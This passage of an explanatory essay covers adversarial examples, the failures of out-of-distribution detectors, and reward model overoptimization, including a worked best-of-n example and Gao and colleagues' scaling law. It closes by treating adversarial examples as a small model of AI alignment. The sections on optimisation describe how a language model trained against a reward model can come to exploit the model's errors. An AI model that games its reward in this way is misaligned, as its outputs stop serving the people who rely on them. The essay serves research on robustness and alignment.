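| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
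| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

A value below 50% is worse than guessing, because the detector ranks most unfamiliar images as more familiar than real CIFAR-100 images. These detectors compute their scores from the network's own outputs or activations, so small pixel changes that sharply alter those also sharply alter the score. Averaging several detectors made the attack harder.

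Adversarial training also helps detect unfamiliar inputs. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that improved detection under attack by up to 58.4% over the previous best. The method addresses both attacks that disguise unfamiliar images and attacks that make the detector reject familiar ones. But resistance to noise-like attacks does not guarantee resistance to other kinds.

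Detectors can also fail on images that nobody has perturbed. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second dataset, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence even though they showed things outside ImageNet's thousand classes. The softmax detector scored 16.2% with a ResNet-50 and 24.8% with a vision transformer, on a measure where chance is 16.67% and perfect detection is 100%. Flagging therefore works for typical unfamiliar images, but much less well for images selected or altered so that the network responds to them as it does to familiar ones.

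### Which inputs each explanation puts at risk

"Unfamiliar" covers very different inputs, and the proposed causes of adversarial examples make different predictions about them:

| Proposed cause | Should fail | Should not fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep linear response | Changes that line up with the gradient | Larger changes in unrelated directions | Noise does far less harm than an attack of the same size |
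| Directions the data never constrain | Traces of new equipment or processing, with results that vary between networks | New objects recorded in the same way | Equally accurate networks score from 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital |
| Test error in high dimensions | A share of any shifted set, smaller for more accurate networks | Most inputs, if ordinary error is low | The straight lines that Miller and colleagues found |
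| Predictive features that people don't see | Inputs on which the pattern no longer goes with the label | Inputs on which the pattern survives | Networks classify images from fine detail alone, and corruptions can remove that detail |
| Superposition | Unusual combinations of many features | Inputs with few active features | Mostly toy networks |

The evidence fits some of these predictions only loosely. If training left part of a network's behaviour undetermined, chance would decide how each network responds to the new stain, and we would expect the spread seen on Camelyon17. But the spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each type of network over ten training runs, so random starting weights can't be the only cause. More varied training images reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

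The straight lines could also have more than one cause. They match the prediction that more accurate networks make fewer errors everywhere, but a network could equally become more accurate by learning better features that happen to still work after the shift. Stevinson and colleagues found that a wider bottleneck improved accuracy on common corruptions but barely changed accuracy under attack. This is some evidence that superposition, or the crowding of features, matters more for unplanned changes than for attacks, although the wider networks were also more accurate on clean images.

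### Inputs chosen by optimisation

Average accuracy is a poor guide to a learned classifier's reliability when someone uses it as an objective and searches for the input with the highest score. For example, developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. An answer can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and this training encourages both kinds of answer.

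Suppose the true quality of candidate answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reward model scores them perfectly, except that it gives one in 10,000 an extra 10 points. A test on 1,000 random answers would probably find no error. If we generate 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score, its true quality is 2.9 on average. If we generate 10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overscored and gets the highest score, so the average true quality falls to 1.6.

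Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its judgements. Then they optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the best, the large model's score followed

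d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and is back at its starting value at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Larger reward models held up better. The "true" score here was itself the output of a network, so the experiment measures how two networks diverge under optimisation and leaves open how closely people would follow the same curve.

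Image classifiers fail under search much more abruptly. When Hein and colleagues searched from noise, every network's mean confidence rose to practically 100% while the images remained noise. A gradient search over the pixels is much stronger than picking the best of many random samples. ImageNet-A shows that selecting from enough ordinary photographs can also find failures.

### Adversarial examples as a small model of alignment

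AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". In both problems, people want a system to behave well on far more inputs than they can check, and training covers only a tiny part of them. The goal of making networks robust to small perturbations of images is easy to state, but after more than a decade of work, networks are still much less robust to them than humans are. Salvatore and colleagues argue that getting the desired behaviour from powerful AI systems may be even harder.

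Networks use some features that are useful but easily subverted. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that these features reveal "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models". The network does what its training rewarded, but the reward left out something people took for granted.

Adversarial training, the usual remedy, is also hard to apply to unfamiliar inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that it copies its labels from nearby training points, which works because a small change rarely alters what a picture shows. But a search for high-scoring plans or answers can end up far from any example a person has judged, with no nearby label to copy. Someone would have to judge the new cases directly, which is slow and assumes that people can judge them correctly.

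There are several reasons to doubt the comparison. The standard attacker can set every pixel and calculate exact gradients, while a system acting in the world can reach only situations that its actions bring about. Developers can also limit the search by penalising answers that stray far from the original model's, or by stopping before the true score falls. In Leo Gao and colleagues' formula, moderate optimisation improves the result. People can also correct a reward model with new ratings once they notice its errors, whereas the classifiers in most of these experiments stay fixed during the attack.

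Small perturbations may also be the wrong thing to study. An adversarial example looks essentially the same to a person as the original, but a harmful plan that a reward model overrates need not resemble a good one. Reznik and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree significantly better with people on images far from the training data. Progress on the standard benchmarks could therefore fail to reduce the failures that matter for alignment. Adversarial examples and overrated plans both arise when a search optimizes a learned score that is accurate on average. Experiments that measure the true score as the search gets stronger test this problem more directly than experiments that set a fixed limit on pixel changes.
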